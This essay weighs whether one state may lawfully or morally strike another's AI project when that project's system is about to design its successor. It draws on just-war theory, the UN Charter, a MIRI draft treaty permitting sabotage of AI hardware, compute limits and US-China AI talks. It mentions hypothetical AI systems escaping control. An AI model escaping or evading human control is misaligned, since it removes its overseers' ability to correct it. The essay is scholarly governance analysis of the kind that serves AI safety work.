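Moral philosophers ask whether an illegal strike could still be right. *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer's standard modern work on the ethics of war, allows a state to strike earlier than Webster would. Walzer requires a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

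Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He doubts that Egypt meant to start the war, but he still thinks Israel acted legitimately, because Egypt's leader had deliberately put Israel in danger and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilized for long. He insists that fear by itself gives no right to attack. He also doesn't count an ordinary arms race as a threat unless one side breaks a formal or tacit limit.

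A may be able to show that waiting increases the risk, but not that B intends to injure anyone. Walzer's remark about limits suggests that A's moral case could be stronger if A and B had agreed that no AI system would design its successor. B's decision to go ahead would then be more than ordinary competition, though it still wouldn't show that B meant to attack.

Luban reaches a similar result by asking whether a moral rule would have good consequences if most states mostly followed it. He concludes that a general permission for preventive war would make war too frequent and too routine. He accepts a narrower permission against "rogue states" that pose grave physical threats, but only the threatened state may act on it. His model of a rogue state is Hitler's Germany, because Hitler had advocated aggression and glorified violence from the start of his political career.

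Luban's narrower rule also excludes threats whose severity is unconnected to the target's deliberate acts, since otherwise it would justify too many wars. B would not be choosing the disaster, though A might say that B's launch would be deliberate, and nothing in the example makes B a rogue state.

### Facts or evidence

Moral philosophers also disagree about whether permission to harm depends on the facts or on the evidence. McMahan holds that people are liable to attack, meaning that attacking them does not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. If they posed no threat, the attack was "objectively unjust", whatever the attacker had reason to believe. On this view, B's engineers keep their right to life even if A's analysts mistakenly conclude that they pose a threat.

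Derek Parfit's mine example, adapted from Donald Regan, shows the appeal of relying on evidence. Floodwater threatens 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. They can close one of three gates. The first saves everyone if the miners are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. The second gate does the reverse. The third saves 90 miners whichever shaft they are in. The rescuers should clearly close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save more people. A brief pause might be a similar option for A and B. It would be unnecessary if the project is safe and perhaps too short if it is dangerous, but it could still be the best choice on the evidence.

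Dipert combines the two approaches. He sets four conditions for a preventive attack: the threat to the nation is substantial, the enemy will eventually attack, its attack would be unjustified, and waiting would seriously increase the risk. In his view, a government makes the right decision if it has strong objective grounds for believing that all four are met. Like Steinhoff, he holds that the preventive attack itself is justified only if those beliefs are also true.

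Dipert is more willing than Walzer or Luban to allow preventive war, but his conditions do little to support A's case, which rests on a 10 percent chance of an accident. He has in mind an "all-but-certain" attack, and compares it to living beside a violent neighbor who has attacked before, has sworn to do so again and has just acquired a mortar.

### Whether B's engineers and civilians are liable

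McMahan tests his view with a case in which doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes that gives him a greater than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. No treatment would help. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to isolate the boy for life, but this would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to make himself liable, and society would owe him compensation. A high probability of future harm is therefore not enough for liability. If it justifies harming an innocent person, it does so only because that harm is the lesser evil, which overrides the person's rights.

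Unlike the boy, B's engineers have chosen to do something that may endanger others. In other work, McMahan considers a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because he knowingly took up an activity with a small risk of killing someone. The philosopher Jonathan Quong disagrees, because the driver acted permissibly and did not treat anyone as lacking rights. On McMahan's view, the engineers could be liable if their system really was about to escape, while on Quong's they probably would not be if they had good reason to consider the project safe.

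Sincerely denying the risk also matters on McMahan's view, because responsibility comes in degrees. An engineer who tested the system carefully and honestly believes the risk is 0.1 percent is less responsible than one who ignored warnings. When the dispute is over how much risk to tolerate, the engineers accept that there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and impose it on everyone anyway. A therefore has a stronger moral complaint against them than against engineers who sincerely deny the risk, even though no legal standard of mistaken belief could help A.

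The case is different for the guards, cleaners and patients who depend on the same power supply. Many of them may sincerely deny the risk, but believing a government's estimate does not create a threat. McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers are liable merely because they are disposed to obey orders to fight unjustly, and thinks conscripts who know nothing of a planned attack bear very little liability. By the same reasoning, civilians are not liable merely because they live in B, vote there or hope to benefit from its technology.

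McMahan considers Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor a strong candidate for legitimate prevention, partly because he believed it caused no casualties. By most accounts it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, which weakens his example. A strike on B's data center would probably kill people too. A would have to show that killing people who were not liable was the lesser evil, counting the lives of B's people equally with those of its own. It would also owe compensation to the survivors and the families of the dead. If B's engineers can become liable by taking part in such a project, so can A's when their own project reaches the same step.

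## Letting a treaty or the Security Council decide

Under every rule considered so far, A decides for itself whether B's project is too dangerous, and other governments judge that decision only after the attack. States could instead decide together, through the UN Security Council or a body they create by treaty.

### What the Security Council could order

The Council can act on a mere "threat to the peace", a phrase the Charter does not define and the Council has used broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, although no government had done anything hostile. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran described as peaceful, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

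If the Council took the same view of B's project, it could order B to postpone its step and admit inspectors. Under Article 41 it could require every UN member to stop selling chips to B, and under Article 42 it could authorize force if it considered milder measures inadequate. It would not have to find that B had broken the law, or choose between 10 percent and 0.1 percent. The 90-day deadline would not in itself prevent the Council from acting, since it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the day the invasion began.

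The UN High-level Panel of 2004 wanted governments to take threats that are not yet imminent to the Security Council, which could authorize preventive force. Its example was a state that acquires the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel reasoned that if the Council refused, there would by definition still be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. It told governments impatient with this answer that allowing one state to act without the Council's approval would mean allowing all states to do so.

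The panel also listed five questions for the Council to ask before authorizing force:

- Is the threat serious enough?
- Is the main purpose to stop it?
- Are there reasonable grounds for thinking that nothing milder would work?
- Is the planned force the minimum necessary?
- Are the consequences of acting likely to be better than those of doing nothing?

A can fairly dispute the panel's claim about time, because the last chance to stop B might pass long before any attack was imminent. This gap in the panel's reasoning doesn't give A a right to strike, and a strike that would only delay the project might fail the fifth question anyway.

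The larger obstacle is the veto. The United States and China are the most likely places for a project like B's, and either could block any order against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but permanent members have often ignored that rule, and it does not cover votes on sanctions or force.

A could also turn to the General Assembly. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly may recommend collective measures when a veto has kept the Council from acting. But the resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a mere threat to the peace, the Assembly could recommend sanctions or inspections, but B would not have to comply.

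Neither China nor the United States seems eager to hand over the decision. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said in September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, but China could support a UN role without agreeing to let the Security Council halt a Chinese project. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

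### Answering afterwards for preventive force

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to allow some preventive attacks without trusting the attacker's word. The proposal covered attacks meant to prevent massive violations of basic human rights. A government would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to have an impartial body review the attack afterwards. If that body found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face penalties, such as compensating the victims. If it found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it would have to share the costs. A government that failed to persuade the Council could turn to a coalition of democracies, under the same system of review.

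This is a proposal for new law, since the Charter gives no group of democracies the power to authorize force. Its advantage is that A would risk something by exaggerating the danger. A government that only wanted to win the AI race might hesitate if investigators would read its intelligence files and it might have to pay for the damage.

The review would work less well for AI than for hidden weapons. Inspectors could search Iraq for chemical stockpiles after the invasion, but after a strike on B's data center nobody could establish whether the risk had been 10 percent. Reviewers could still check whether A's evidence was genuine, whether A had withheld test results that contradicted its case, and whether it had halted its own project. They could therefore detect dishonesty more easily than a poor estimate made honestly.

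Another weakness is that a powerful attacker might refuse to pay, as the United States did after the *Nicaragua* judgment. Having to pay would not deter a government convinced that everyone might die, and one that expected to gain an enormous lead might think the lead worth the money. The coalition would also have trouble looking impartial. It would be a group of democracies judging a rival if B were China. If B were the United States, many of the judges would be its allies.

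### A draft treaty that permits sabotage

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would settle more of this in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

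The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article I bars parties from developing such a system or trying to. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, parties must also avoid work that materially advances toward it. They must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries that have not joined, and the draft bars those countries from owning the most important AI hardware.

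Article XII of the draft treaty provides for "Protective Actions." The paper's main text is vague about them. After diplomacy and sanctions, states could "escalate to other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. A companion version of the treaty, published online, explicitly permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and its supporting facilities.

In that version, any party may act alone once there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the treaty's main prohibitions or imminently intends to. The target does not have to be a party to the treaty. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it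 will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to retaliate, and not to treat a Protective Action that meets these requirements as aggression or as grounds for using force.

These conditions would improve on a purely private decision, because A would need evidence of a prohibited activity and could no longer attack B's project merely because A's own estimate was 10 percent. But A would still judge that evidence itself, and an executive council would review the action only afterwards. The duty to limit harm to civilians is also looser than under the existing law of armed conflict, because the acting state must limit harm only where practical and "subject to mission requirements".

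The two versions set up different institutions. In the online version, the council reports its findings to a conference of all the parties. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, and all its proactive decisions require consensus. If that council had to approve a finding of abuse, either country could block a finding against itself, and the draft would reproduce the Security Council's main defect in disputes between the two.

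A simple improvement to the treaty would be to require the coalition's technical body to confirm a violation before anyone used force, unless a system was already escaping. This would delay A by days or weeks, but other governments would not have to rely on A's word alone.

### Whether states can consent in advance

A state may invite foreign forces onto its territory for a particular operation. The draft requires much broader consent, because every party would accept future attacks on its own soil by states it could not choose and at times it could not predict.

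Some treaties come close to this. Under its founding treaty of 2000, the African Union may intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity if its assembly of leaders decides to. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order if they could not agree on joint action. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops remain on the island. The MIRI draft prohibits permanent occupation, but Cyprus shows that an operation can go far beyond the purpose that justified it.

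Critics of such clauses argue that states cannot sign away the ban on aggression, because the ban is a peremptory norm and any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Defenders reply that force used with genuine consent is not aggression, just as surgery with a patient's consent is not assault. The defenders seem right where consent is specific and still exists. A clause that lets any party attack any other on "credible evidence" is far less specific than the African Union's clause, which names three grave crimes and requires a collective decision.

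The case is harder when B consented years ago and objects now. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's operations in the Congo, the International Court held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any particular formality. Uganda was relying mainly on informal consent, however, whereas B would have signed a treaty, and a state can't normally cancel a treaty obligation by announcing that it has changed its mind. But the Charter was written to prevent states from bombing a country over its government's protests, and many lawyers would require B's consent to exist at the time of the attack.

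In practice, governments have treated a state's current objection as decisive. In December 2015 the African Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was growing, and threatened to invoke the intervention clause if the government refused. Burundi refused and said it would treat the troops as invaders, and the Union's leaders declined to send them. Their reasons were political as well as legal, but A would be relying on a weaker clause than the Union's against a much stronger state than Burundi.

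B could also leave the treaty openly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI treaty copied that period, B could give notice about 90 days before its planned step and no longer be bound when it took that step. A longer notice period, with inspectors on site throughout, would be safer.

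Even if B's advance consent to force were invalid, its promise not to build the system would still matter. If B broke that promise, A would have the specific breach it needs to justify countermeasures.

### States outside the treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. If State C never joined the AI treaty and started a project like B's, the parties might promise one another not to call an attack on C aggression, but that promise would not bind C. C could still defend itself and ask its allies for help. An ally that had signed the AI treaty would have promised not to obstruct an attack that the UN Charter forbids, but under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties.

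The draft relies on self-defense. Its companion version cites Article 51 and argues that defending against superintelligence may require preemptive action because it would threaten everyone very quickly. Without consent, that argument has the same problems as A's. A treaty can record its parties' belief that a project is a threat, but Article 51 requires an armed attack, and C's research is not one. The draft also applies "imminently" to the wrong event, since an attacker would have to show that C was about to conduct prohibited research rather than attack someone. And some parties to the Charter cannot broaden Article 51 for the others by agreeing on a new reading.

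If nearly every state joined the treaty, and those states repeatedly claimed and accepted such a right, their conduct could eventually change customary law. Until then, the treaty's reference to Article 51 has political value but probably adds no legal authority.

The Security Council would give the parties a better legal route to C. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, two of the five vetoes would no longer be an obstacle. The Council could then impose some of the treaty's limits on every country, much as it ordered all states in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and it could authorize force against a state that refused. Russia, France or Britain might still veto these measures, but an agreement between the two leading AI powers would do more to make Council action possible than any clause about self-defense. That agreement would not help if one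 of those two powers was the state breaking the rules.

### From a disputed risk to an agreed limit

A treaty can be useful even if nobody uses military force to enforce it, because it can replace the argument over 10 percent and 0.1 percent with a question inspectors can answer. The main measure in the MIRI draft is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column of the table applies to the largest group of chips an owner could keep without monitoring, equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It assumes the chips run at half their maximum speed.

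| Operations | Rule above this level | Time to reach it on unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | About 2 weeks |
| 10^23 | No further training of a model that already exists | About 5 months |
| 10^24 | No new training | About 4 years |

The top limit is strict. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. They admit that nobody knows what amount is dangerous, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be fatal.

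Under the draft, the parties would also presume that a developer that exceeds the limits without authorization aims to build superintelligence. A would no longer have to prove B's purpose or defend its own estimate of the risk. The International Court declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*, but governments can agree to reverse it.

A and B would still have to negotiate the number, and their different estimates of the risk would lead them to favor different ones. But they could agree on a limit without agreeing on the risk, just as drivers can accept a speed limit while disagreeing about how dangerous it is to drive faster. B might accept a limit because it would also bind A, preserve much of B's six-month lead and remove the threat of sabotage. A might accept a higher limit than it wanted because the alternative was no limit.

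A limit on training might still miss B's planned step, since B's system will be running, not being trained, while it designs its successor. The draft focuses on training because controls on running systems would be more intrusive. The limit would also permit more capable systems as training methods improved. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today.

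For this reason the draft also restricts research, which is harder to check than electricity or chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft assumes this will be manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That is less reassuring if an AI system does most of the research, since inspectors would have fewer people to interview. A treaty between A and B would probably need a direct rule, for instance that no AI system may run experiments on its successor unless testers from both countries have examined its controls.

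How well a treaty's limits can be enforced depends on its inspection rules. In the MIRI draft, the executive council approves surprise inspections. If approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data center. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote, so no state can veto an inspection of itself. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky.

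A finding that B had crossed a limit would not by itself make a strike lawful, just as Iran's breach of its inspection duties did not. But it would give B a clear way to end the dispute.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but not about limits of this kind. Participants in earlier talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese side dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But in November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

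China and the United States began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

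The channel does involve a threshold, but it would determine when one government calls the other, not when a project should be stopped. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that each government will first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two will then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could be one trigger.

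Even the reporting threshold was unsettled in mid-November. Public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said a week earlier that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help resolve disagreements about what a system can do, but each government would still decide for itself which results were unacceptable.

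Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would not restrict a laboratory whose system was designing its successor.

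The next session of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place, and they describe no agreed level of capability, computation or risk at which either country would have to stop a project.

Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to the dispute between A and B, but a rule tied to release might still come too late, because B's system would design its successor inside the laboratory before B released anything. The incident channel would not help A during the 90 days either, because a step that B has planned and considers safe is not an incident.
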